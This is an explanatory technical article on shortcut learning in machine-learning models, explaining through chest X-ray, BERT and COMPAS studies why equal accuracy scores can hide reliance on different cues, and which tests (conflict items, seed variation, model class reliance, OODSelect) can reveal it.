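# Why accuracy alone cannot show what a model relies on, and which tests can

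## What an accuracy score measures, and what it means to rely on a pathway

Machine-learning models learn to classify images or text from labeled examples, and they can reach right answers from evidence their designers never meant them to use. Researchers call this shortcut learning. In a well-documented case, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from American hospitals for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Their main model, trained on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, scored 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals but 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

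The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2 percent) than in those from NIH (1.2 percent) or Indiana (1.0 percent). Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners used on inpatients, and the labeling software there also labeled pneumonia more liberally. Because the rates differ so much, a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scores 0.861 on the pooled test set of 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 22,062 NIH images. In about 73 percent of all pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, the sick patient is at Mount Sinai and the healthy one is at NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. In another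 25 percent, both patients are from the same hospital, so the rule ties and gets half credit. The total is 0.73 + 0.125, or about 0.86.

The rule is useless within a single hospital. The network also scored lower there: 0.805 on Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on NIH alone. Its 0.815 in Indiana was slightly higher than both. The 0.931 was unusually high, probably because the network could raise its score by telling two hospitals apart.

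### What a held-out score supports

Developers usually split their labeled data at random into three parts. They fit the model on one, choose its settings on another, and keep the third, the held-out test set, for the final evaluation. Zech and colleagues split by patient, so that no NIH or Mount Sinai patient appeared in two parts. Aggregate accuracy is the share of all test items that the model answers correctly. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes predictive benchmarks, which rank models by scores like this, as the dominant way to evaluate machine-learning models.

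A random split makes the test set in-distribution: it comes from the same source as the training data. Data from a different source, such as the Indiana images, are out-of-distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe what a good in-distribution score supports as a "contract" about aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. In symbols, the test estimates

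R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P,

where f is the model, P is the distribution behind the training data, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one 0, then R_P is one minus the accuracy.

The formula applies only to P, so an estimate for P puts no limit on the error under another distribution. It is an average, so a model can satisfy it and still fail on nearly every member of a small group. It also includes only the model's answers, not how the model arrived at them. A bigger test set fixes none of this. A model that gets 90 percent of 1,000 items right has a 95 percent interval of roughly 88 to 92 percent, and testing it on 100,000 items only narrows the interval around the same average.

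Accuracy also depends on how common the condition is and where the developers set the cut-off. Only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so a program that always answers "no pneumonia" would be 99 percent accurate there. The network, with a cut-off low enough to catch at least 95 percent of cases, was right on 23.8 percent of the images. This is why medical papers tend to report AUC, though AUC does not show how well a network performs at a particular cut-off. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested a network trained on NIH images on images from Stanford, where its average AUC over eight shared findings fell from 0.857 to 0.824. With the cut-offs tuned at NIH, the share of edema cases it caught fell from 42.4 percent to 0.8 percent, even though its AUC for edema stayed above 0.82. A network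 can also do better on out-of-distribution data. At two hospitals in Hanoi, the same network's average AUC over ten findings rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because the labels there were cleaner.

### Cues, shortcuts and pathways

In a toy experiment from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The moons were also smaller, so shape, position and the number of white pixels all predicted the answer. The network relied on position, although people would use shape. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer predicted the answer.

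| Term | Meaning | In the pneumonia case |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | Any property of the input that predicts the answer in the test data, whether or not the model should use it | Cloudy patches in the lung; marks that identify the hospital |
| Intended feature | The evidence the model is supposed to use, expected to stay predictive in deployment | Cloudy patches in the lung |
| Shortcut | A cue that predicts the answer in the training and test data but may stop doing so in deployment | Marks that identify the hospital |
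| Pathway | A route from some part of the input to the model's answer, identified by the information it uses or by the internal computation that carries it | The route from those marks to the pneumonia score |
| Reliance | How much the model's answers change when someone changes a cue and holds everything else fixed | The shift in the score when only the hospital marks change |
| Mixed reliance | Use of both the intended feature and a shortcut, on the same items or on different ones | A score that draws on the lungs and on the hospital marks |

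Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on what the model is meant to do. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on who is judging, and nothing in the star and moon training pictures shows that shape is the right cue. A test set with the same layout cannot distinguish between the candidate rules either, so models can have the same accuracy on it and behave differently on other data.

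The pneumonia network probably relied on a mix of signals. It ranked patients well above chance within each hospital, where the hospital's identity is no help, so it must have used other information too. That information may not have come only from the lungs. Within Mount Sinai, inpatient wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their portable X-rays apart without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 percent, against 32.8 percent in the emergency department), so recognizing the department could have helped predict it.

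### Present, encoded, used

A model relies on a cue when its answers depend on that cue. People often confuse this with the cue being present in the data or the model encoding it internally.

A cue is present if someone can recover it from the input. Zech and colleagues trained a network, separate from their pneumonia model, to identify the hospital, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right. But the network did not need the token. In a sample of 100 NIH images, each divided into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty. These results don't show what the pneumonia model had learned, because the network that produced them made no diagnoses. Geirhos and colleagues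 later mistakenly attributed the near-perfect hospital identification to the pneumonia model itself.

A model encodes a cue if its internal numbers contain information about it. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the cue from those numbers while the model stays frozen. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks can detect a patient's race from a chest X-ray. The researchers also recovered race from the internal features of a network trained to detect disease, and warned that such models risk using it. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) responded that finding a cue in the features is not enough to show that the final layer uses it.

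Suppose a model's disease score is the sum of two features, while race happens to follow from their difference. One patient has the features (3, 1) and another has (1, 3). A probe can tell the two groups apart perfectly because the differences are 2 and −2, even though both patients have a disease score of 4. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that sentence representations in language models can likewise encode linguistic properties that the main task does not need.

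A model's features can encode a patient characteristic that a classifier built on them barely uses. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six pretrained image models on 230,697 X-rays from one hospital. For each characteristic, they subtracted from the model's features whatever a linear formula could predict from that characteristic, retrained a simple classifier for ten findings on the remainder, and recorded the drop in AUC. A probe could read the patient's sex from the original features with an AUC of 0.942, yet removing sex lowered the classifier's AUC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read, at 0.774, but removing it lowered the AUC by 0.018, the largest drop among the 24 characteristics. Kim and colleagues note that the subtraction removed only linear traces, and a more flexible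 probe still recovered sex afterward with an AUC of 0.97. A drop near zero therefore shows that the study's simple classifiers relied little on a characteristic, but other models built on the same features might still use it. The drops are also associations, so the one for heart failure may partly reflect other things in the image that occur with it.

For the pneumonia network, the best evidence of use comes from an experiment on the training data. Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and trained a network on each group. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals.

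| Pneumonia rate in the data | AUC on new images from the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9.9% at NIH, 0.1% at Mount Sinai | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted pneumonia, the higher the network scored on images from the hospitals it was trained on. The score rose even when nearly all the pneumonia was at NIH (last row), so the rise is hard to explain by Mount Sinai's patients being sicker in general, which would make them easy to rank above NIH's without using hospital marks. The drop in Indiana is less certain than the rise, because it rests on 39 positive images and the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. The evidence is also indirect, because it compares networks trained on different data. Nobody altered the hospital marks in an image to see whether one network's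 answer changed.

### Pathways from the outside and from the inside

That missing test would have been an outside test, in which the tester changes some of the information in the input and reads the model's answers without looking inside the model. D'Amour and colleagues call evaluations on specially designed inputs stress tests. The definition of reliance used here also refers only to inputs and answers. But a pathway can also mean the computation that carries the information, including which layers or units pass the cue along toward the answer.

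Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, attached 17 probes along the image-processing part of MedCLIP, a medical model trained on X-rays and written reports. In one task, they trained each probe to predict pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and tracked how confident the predictions became from layer to layer. Doctors treat pneumothorax with a chest drain, so a visible drain is an obvious shortcut. Confidence was similar for images with and without drains until the 13th of 16 blocks and diverged after that, while in a comparison of scanners it jumped as early as the third block. Pedersen and colleagues take these patterns as signs of shortcuts that emerge at different depths. The evidence is thin, as they partly acknowledge. The scanner comparison had only four positive cases from one of the two manufacturers, and three of five images that they checked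 by eye had a drain despite a "no drain" label. More generally, probes locate information without showing that later layers use it, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that some of what a probe finds may be "leftover" from earlier processing.

A test on a model's input cannot replace a test on its internal parts, or vice versa. If painting over the metal token leaves the pneumonia score unchanged, the model did not need the token on those images, but it may still identify the hospital from image compression or from text in a corner. If switching off an internal unit that responds to the token (an internal intervention, one form of ablation) leaves the score unchanged, a second unit may carry the same information, in which case the model still relies on the token. If painting over the token does change the score, the tester knows that the model relies on it but not which part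 of the network to repair.

### When the difference matters

A user can tolerate a shortcut if the cue keeps its link to the answer. A program that classifies X-rays in a closed archive using their hospital marks will stay about as accurate as it was in testing. The shortcut becomes a problem when the link can change after deployment, for example because the model moves to another hospital or the hospital buys new scanners.

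Sometimes deployment itself breaks the link between a cue and the diagnosis. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied strongly on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous. A tool meant to help with that judgment would be used before anyone had drawn on the skin. Similarly, Zech and colleagues warn that a model that relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs could miss the condition in an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated.

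Other shortcuts may work everywhere and still make a model less useful. Doctors tend to order portable X-rays for patients who are too ill to be moved, and a pneumonia model could learn to raise its score for any portable image. It might stay accurate across hospitals while giving doctors little information they did not already have when they ordered the scan.

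## Why models with the same accuracy can rely on different pathways

Most shortcuts predict the answer often, but not always. For example, a model that detects collapsed lungs might use chest drains as a shortcut. In most test images, the shortcut gives the correct answer because the lung has collapsed and there is a drain, or there is neither. These images are agreement items. In the others, the conflict items, the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The lung may have collapsed so recently that nobody has inserted a drain, or it may have recovered with the drain still in place.

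### One equation, two unknowns

If p is the share of agreement items in the test set, then

accuracy = p × (accuracy on agreement items) + (1 − p) × (accuracy on conflict items).

The two accuracies on the right side of the equation are unknown until someone scores agreement and conflict items separately, because one equation cannot determine two unknowns. Suppose a test set has 9,500 agreement items and 500 conflict items, so p = 0.95, and three models each get 9,500 of the 10,000 images right.

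| Model | Agreement items | Conflict items | Overall, p = 0.95 | Overall, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, uses the intended feature | 95% (9,025 right) | 95% (475 right) | 95% | 95% |
| B, uses only the shortcut | 100% (9,500 right) | 0% (none right) | 95% | 50% |
| C, mixed reliance | 97.9% (9,300 right) | 40% (200 right) | 95% | 69% |

The last column shows each model's overall accuracy at a hospital where the drain agrees with the diagnosis only half the time, assuming each model keeps its accuracy on each kind of item. B does no better than chance there. A developer who knows p for a planned site can use the same equation to estimate a model's accuracy before deployment.

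A and B tie because A's 475 mistakes on agreement items cancel out the 475 conflict items that only A gets right. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of language models that judge which speaker in a conversation was at fault, breaks down accuracy differences in the same way. The judge's accuracy minus a crude predictor's equals the judge's gains (items only the judge gets right) minus its losses (items only the predictor gets right). With B as the crude predictor, A has 475 gains and 475 losses, and C has 200 of each. Both differences are zero, so it makes sense to report losses as well as gains, as the study does.

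### What a high score can rule out

A high enough score does limit how badly a model can do on conflict items. Write a for overall accuracy. Conflict accuracy is lowest when the model gets every agreement item right, and highest when it gets as many of them wrong as the total allows. It must therefore lie between

max(0, (a − p)/(1 − p)) and min(1, a/(1 − p)).

At a = 0.95 and p = 0.95, conflict accuracy can be anywhere from 0 to 1. At a = 0.99, the model makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 images. Even if all of them fall on the 500 conflict items, it gets 400 of those right, or 80 percent. The table gives the lowest possible conflict accuracy for other test sets.

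| Overall accuracy | 1% conflict items | 5% conflict items | 10% conflict items | 20% conflict items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 99% | 0% | 80% | 90% | 95% |

Conflict items are those where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A model's accuracy guarantees that it answered some of them correctly only when its error rate is below their share of the test set. A model with 99 percent accuracy could still follow the shortcut every time if conflict items make up 1 percent of the test set. Political scientists use the same method to bound each racial group's turnout when they know only a precinct's racial makeup and total turnout.

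A tester needs to know p to use the bound, and nobody can calculate p for a shortcut they have not thought of. The bound also treats the measured shares as exact, although shares measured on a small test set have sampling error.

If p = 1, as in the star and moon pictures that Geirhos and colleagues used for training, there are no conflict items, so no way of scoring the items can tell the pathways apart.

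### AUC, F1 and benchmark averages

Changing the metric does not solve this. F1, a common alternative to accuracy, combines precision (the share of the model's positive answers that are correct) with recall (the share of actual positives it finds). It equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false alarms and missed cases in the whole test set. If half of the 10,000 images show a collapsed lung, and each model's 500 errors are half false alarms and half missed cases, then A, B and C all have an F1 of 0.95.

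AUC is an average over pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, so splitting patients into two groups produces four kinds of pair. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) introduced xAUC, the chance that the model ranks a sick patient from one group above a healthy patient from the other. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives the full formula, in which the overall AUC is a weighted sum of two within-group AUCs and two xAUCs, so different combinations of these four values can produce the same overall AUC.

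Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network, which scored 0.931 on pooled images from Mount Sinai and NIH, shows how much the weights matter. The shares below are calculated from the number of images and the pneumonia rate at each hospital.

| Sick patient | Healthy patient | Share of all pairs | Chance of a correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.5% | 0.805 |
| NIH | NIH | 6.7% | 0.733 |
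| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | about 0.98 or higher |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | not determined |

Zech and colleagues published the two within-hospital values. The 0.98 comes from solving the equation, assuming the network ranked every pair in the last row correctly. If it ranked any of them incorrectly, the value must be higher. The network was therefore much better at ranking patients from different hospitals than patients from the same one. The pooled AUC alone cannot show this, because a network that ranked all four kinds of pair correctly 93.1 percent of the time would have the same AUC.

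The pooled AUC can also be too low. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) points out that a model can rank patients well within every group and still have a poor pooled AUC because its scores are not comparable between groups.

A benchmark average adds more terms to the sum because each task has its own share of agreement items. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, includes a check in which language models see the answer choices but not the question. Models scored much higher on items they could answer this way than on the rest, so the same model would average higher on a benchmark with more of them. These items don't necessarily contain shortcuts, because a model may choose correctly for legitimate reasons, such as knowing that the other choices are false. Accuracy was, if anything, slightly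 lower on items that the toolkit flagged as containing actual shortcuts.

### Why agreement items fit either pathway

Suppose a tester scores the two kinds of item separately and finds that model C gets 97.9 percent of agreement items and 40 percent of conflict items right. The tester still does not know how C answered the agreement items. The drain and the lung both indicate the correct answer there, so C could have used either pathway or both.

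We can conclude from the conflict items that C also uses the lung in 40 percent of the agreement items only if the two kinds of item are alike in everything except the cue. Suppose a model relies on the drain when it is clearly visible and on the lung when it is not. If the drains are faint in the conflict items and clear in the agreement items, the model could get nearly everything right on both, just like a model that always uses the lung. Yet erasing the drain from an agreement item could change its answer, so someone has to edit the drain in those images to tell the two models apart.

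### Underspecification

A training pipeline consists of a model design, a dataset, a training procedure and a held-out test, and it returns one of the many models that the design allows. D'Amour and colleagues call a pipeline underspecified if it could return many models with about the same held-out performance, much as a system with fewer equations than unknowns can have many solutions. These models can behave differently on other data. If the pipeline selects only on the held-out score, the choice among them is arbitrary.

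Their simplest example is a simulated epidemic. In a standard model of infection, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early in the outbreak, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, and only this difference can be estimated from the case counts. An infection with β = 1.1 that lasts 1 day and one with β = 0.15 that lasts 20 days both grow at a rate of 0.1 per day. But later in the simulation, the one-day infection peaks with about 0.4 percent of the population infected at once, and the 20-day infection peaks with about 30 percent. A forecaster could fit the early data perfectly and predict either peak.

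Underspecification differs from a conflict between the training data and the task. In a conflict, the shortcut contains information that the intended feature lacks, so the best-scoring model has to use it. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of ink that doctors drew around skin lesions, since the doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show. The three-model example can produce either situation, depending on p. At p = 0.95, A and B tie, so the score gives no reason to prefer either. At p = 0.97, B would score 97 percent and A would still score 95, so a developer who picks the highest-scoring model would choose B, which uses the shortcut.

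When a developer trains the same pipeline twice, the same defect should appear both times if the data and the task conflict, but defects should vary between runs if the pipeline is underspecified. At least in principle, a developer can remove the shortcut from an underspecified pipeline without losing held-out accuracy. In a conflict, removing it lowers the held-out score unless the data change. The pneumonia network looks more like a conflict, since Zech and colleagues found that the score rose when the hospital became a better predictor.

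D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. On ordinary test data, their precision-recall scores ranged only from 34.6 to 36.6 out of 100. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Time and test orders partly reflect hospital routine, so these changes should have had little effect on a model that relied only on the patient's physiology. Instead, scores fell and varied more between versions, which suggests that the versions tended to use these cues but to different degrees. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test, so at least that cue was not needed to reach the same score.

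### Same training, different random seed

To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues run the same training pipeline repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the model's starting values. They check that the resulting models perform equally well on held-out data and then compare them on stress tests.

In one imaging experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so a copy one standard deviation above the average would get about 22 percent right and a copy one below would get about 17 percent. A copy's score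 on the held-out photographs did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones.

The copies also disagreed more on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. In the categories that both collections share, two copies gave different answers to about 25 percent of the ImageNet photographs and 51 percent of the ObjectNet photographs. Some of that increase is unsurprising, because the copies were right on only 26 percent of the ObjectNet photographs, and two copies that are both wrong can give different wrong answers. Neither test identifies the cue that the copies used differently.

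A language experiment in the same paper comes closer to measuring reliance on a known cue. The researchers trained five copies of BERT, a 2018 language model, from scratch. They then trained each copy further (fine-tuned it) 20 separate times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 resulting models scored between 96.0 and 96.5 percent on held-out text.

The stress test used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to a person named by profession or to someone else, with enough context to show which. The researchers changed the pronoun's gender and recorded how much each model's probability for the profession shifted. They compared these shifts with the share of women in each profession in the United States. A model that ignores the stereotype should show no correlation. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some models relied on the stereotype much more than others. Accuracy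 was almost no help in identifying those models, since the rank correlation between accuracy and the gender measure was 0.08, with a confidence interval that included zero.

The widest gap comes from an earlier paper, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, in which McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the standard test, but between 0 and 66.2 percent on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor." These pairs are conflict items for the word-overlap shortcut, because the second sentence does not follow from the first, but a model that relies on shared words would conclude that it does.

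*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the models that did relatively well on a set of such word-overlap pairs as using syntax, and those that failed as treating a sentence roughly like an unordered bag of words. It also cites a later finding that the two groups lie in separate basins of the training loss, which means that gradually changing one group's internal settings to match the other's would produce intermediate models that perform worse than either. This makes it less likely that the groups are two ends of one continuous spread.

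### How much of the variation is noise

Some of the difference in scores between seeds comes from the limited size of the test set. Two models that are equally good in general will miss different items, so their scores on a limited sample will differ. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases, and separated this noise from real differences in performance. For the smaller model, scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation of true performance was only 0.21. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation came from real differences between runs.

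Chance differences between models are the biggest concern in the medical experiments, where the test groups are small. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The copies differed more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the 3,712 ordinary test images, and a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample did not explain this (p = 0.007). The evidence from a skin-condition model was weaker. Its ten copies varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could easily account for the variation in three of the four types examined, and the researchers call the remaining result exploratory.

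The models in these experiments are small by today's standards. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared language models of different sizes and measured how much the predictions for each word or word fragment differed between models trained with different seeds. Late in training, larger models became more alike again, while smaller ones never did. Scale may therefore reduce the effect of the seed. But the measure is an average, and predictions converged more slowly and less reliably for rare words than for common ones. Two large models could make similar predictions on average and still differ on the unusual inputs where a shortcut fails.

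D'Amour and colleagues also found that a much larger image classifier's performance still varied more under some distortions than on ordinary photographs. They acknowledge that larger models trained on more data tend to do better on both ordinary tests and stress tests, but that trend cannot help a developer choose between models with the same score on ordinary tests.

### The range of reliance among good models

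Retraining with new seeds samples only some of the models a developer could have obtained. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) instead look for the least and the most a model can rely on a variable while still predicting well.

They begin with a measure for one model. Model reliance is the ratio

MR = (expected loss with the variable scrambled) / (expected loss on the original data).

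The tester scrambles a variable by giving each case the value from another, randomly chosen case. The variable keeps its distribution but is no longer related to the answer. A ratio of 1 means scrambling leaves the loss unchanged, and a ratio of 2 means the loss doubles.

If half of the patients have a collapsed lung, a scrambled drain agrees with the diagnosis half the time. Each of models A, B and C then has the accuracy it had at p = 0.5, provided that it performs equally well on scrambled and natural items of each kind. A's error rate stays at 5 percent, for a ratio of 1. B's rises from 5 to 50 percent, for a ratio of 10, and C's rises to 31 percent, for a ratio of about 6.2. The ratio can miss changed answers, because an answer that becomes right offsets one that becomes wrong.

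Fisher and colleagues then consider every model in a chosen class, such as all linear models, whose loss is no more than a small margin ε above that of a reference model. They call these models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest MR in the set. If A, B and C were the whole set, the range would be 1 to 10. If the top of the range is close to 1, developers can drop the variable with little effect on performance. If the bottom is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on it. When the range is wide, a model's good performance is weak evidence of how much it relies on the variable.

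The researchers applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They could not inspect the tool, so they used public records for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to build models that predict its violence score. They set ε at 10 percent of a cross-validated estimate of the loss.

| Variables scrambled together | MR of the reference model | Range among good models |
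|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 |
| Age, prior offenses and whether the charge is a felony | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 |

An analyst who looked only at the reference model would find that scrambling race and sex raises its loss by 9 percent. In other models with nearly the same accuracy, the same scrambling might raise the loss by as much as 56 percent or not at all. Every good model in the class relies on the second group of variables.

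Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role in COMPAS scores. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that their class of models contains a good model that relies on race and sex, or on unmeasured stand-ins for them, as much as COMPAS does. They also warn that the second group of variables contains some racial information, because unequal arrest rates can make prior offenses a partial stand-in for race.

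Models with the same accuracy tend to differ widely in which variables they rely on when those variables carry overlapping information, because a model can then predict well from any of them. D'Amour and colleagues found an example in genetics, where neighboring variants often occur together. They built 1,000 linear models of eye pressure, each using a different choice of variants from the same correlated clusters. The models performed about equally well on British participants but varied much more on non-British ones, and the rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

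Fisher and colleagues offer a conditional version of their measure for such situations. It scrambles a variable only among cases that match on the other variables, so it measures only the information that the others don't contain. It also avoids the impossible combinations that ordinary scrambling can create. But close matches are rare when there are many variables or the variables are continuous, and the tester then needs extra assumptions to estimate the result.

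Calculating the full range is practical for linear models and some more flexible related models, but Fisher and colleagues describe it as an open problem for neural networks. Developers can still retrain a network with several seeds and measure each copy's reliance, although the spread they find may understate the true range. The range also describes only what good models could do, so finding where a particular model falls within it requires testing that model.

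## Whether accuracy on data from a new source settles the matter

Developers who suspect a shortcut often test their model on labeled data from a new source, such as a hospital that contributed nothing to the training set. If the shortcut stops working there, the model's average accuracy should fall. Models A, B and C all score 95 percent on the original images, but they score 95, 50 and 69 percent on a set where the drain matches the diagnosis in only half the images.

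In practice, two sources differ in many ways at once, and the shortcut may work just as well at the new one.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, made the best case for trusting average accuracy. They trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and measured their accuracy on test data from the training source and from other sources. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the points usually fell close to a rising straight line, so models that did better on data from the training source also did better on new data. This was true of both neural networks and much older methods. Training a model for longer or on more data moved it along the same line.

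The line is straight only on a probit scale. Equal steps in accuracy do not mean the same thing everywhere, since going from 98 to 99 percent halves a model's errors and going from 50 to 51 percent barely changes them. The probit transform therefore replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), the point on a standard bell curve with a share a of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1, and 97.7 percent becomes about 2. A line on this scale has the form

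Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = m × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + c.

For example, if m = 1 and c = −0.5, a model with 95 percent accuracy on familiar data would get about 87 percent on new data, and one with 99 percent would get about 97 percent.

The fit was often very close. Miller and colleagues report R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. It was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and tested on a newer collection built in the same way. It was 0.984 for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. R² was lower for photographs from wildlife cameras at new locations, at 0.881 for models first trained on ImageNet and 0.536 for models trained from scratch.

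Researchers repeatedly found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data also had higher accuracy on new data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that researchers often took this pattern as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare. If a shortcut raises accuracy on familiar data and lowers it on new data, the models that rely on it most should do best on the familiar data and worst on the new data.

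But the slope reflects only differences between models. If every model relied on the same shortcut to the same degree, they would all lose accuracy on the new data and stay in the same order, so a rising line can't rule out that a given model uses a shortcut.

### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found exceptions themselves. One was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, in which models look for breast cancer that has spread. Models with 95 percent accuracy at the training hospitals scored between about 50 percent (chance) and 95 percent at a new hospital. Underspecification would produce this spread, which is the same as the one between models A and B.

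In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found downward slopes in the same collection. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained the last layer of each 100 times, varying the seed and the number of passes through the training data. For nearly all the networks, the versions that did better at the training hospitals did worse at the new one. The differences at the training hospitals were very small, but the slope became obvious when they added versions trained to use different features from one another.

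An earlier study had found only a vertical band of points in this collection. Teney and colleagues reproduced the band by plotting all ten networks together and keeping only the versions trained for ten passes. They also found downward slopes, to varying extents, in four of five other collections. So the direction of the slope can depend on which models the researchers include. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows theoretically that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the slope.

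This also matters when choosing a model, because a developer who keeps the version with the highest in-distribution accuracy may discard the one that would do best at the new hospital.

### Searching for the items where better models do worse

The slope may be negative for part of a test set even when it is positive for the whole set. Suppose a new hospital supplies 10,000 images, 2,000 of which contain a misleading cue. Model X beats model Y on familiar data.

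| | 2,000 misleading images | Other 8,000 images | All 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60% (1,200 right) | 95% (7,600 right) | 88% |
| Model Y | 70% (1,400 right) | 85% (6,800 right) | 82% |

X still does better on average, so the overall scores fit the rising line, although a patient in the first group would be better off with Y.

Salaudeen and colleagues built a method called OODSelect to search for such groups when nobody knows which cue defines them. It has four steps:

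1. Train many models on the familiar data and measure each one's accuracy on a held-out familiar test set.
2. Run every model on every item from the new source and record whether it was right.
3. Choose a subset size S and search for S items on which accuracy has the most negative correlation with familiar accuracy.
4. Calculate the correlation again using models that had no part in the search.

There are far too many subsets to try them all. OODSelect therefore gives each item j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimize

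corr(familiar accuracy, accuracy on the weighted items) + λ(S − Σs_j)².

The second term keeps the total weight close to S. Both accuracies are on the probit scale. The researchers used 60 percent of the models for the search, 20 percent to choose among its results, and the last 20 percent to compute the final correlation.

Their strongest result comes from chest X-rays. They trained 1,800 models on four public collections to tell X-rays with any abnormal finding from those with none, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth collection. The correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the new images was 0.86 over all the new images, but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000 (77 percent). Resampling gave estimates of 0.85 and −0.46. The table uses the resampled values because they are also available for the two controls, which are random subsets and the items that models most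 often got wrong.

| New source | All items | Subset size | OODSelect | Random subset | Most often wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Wildlife cameras (Terra Incognita) | 0.89 | 1,000 | −0.77 | 0.89 | −0.24 |
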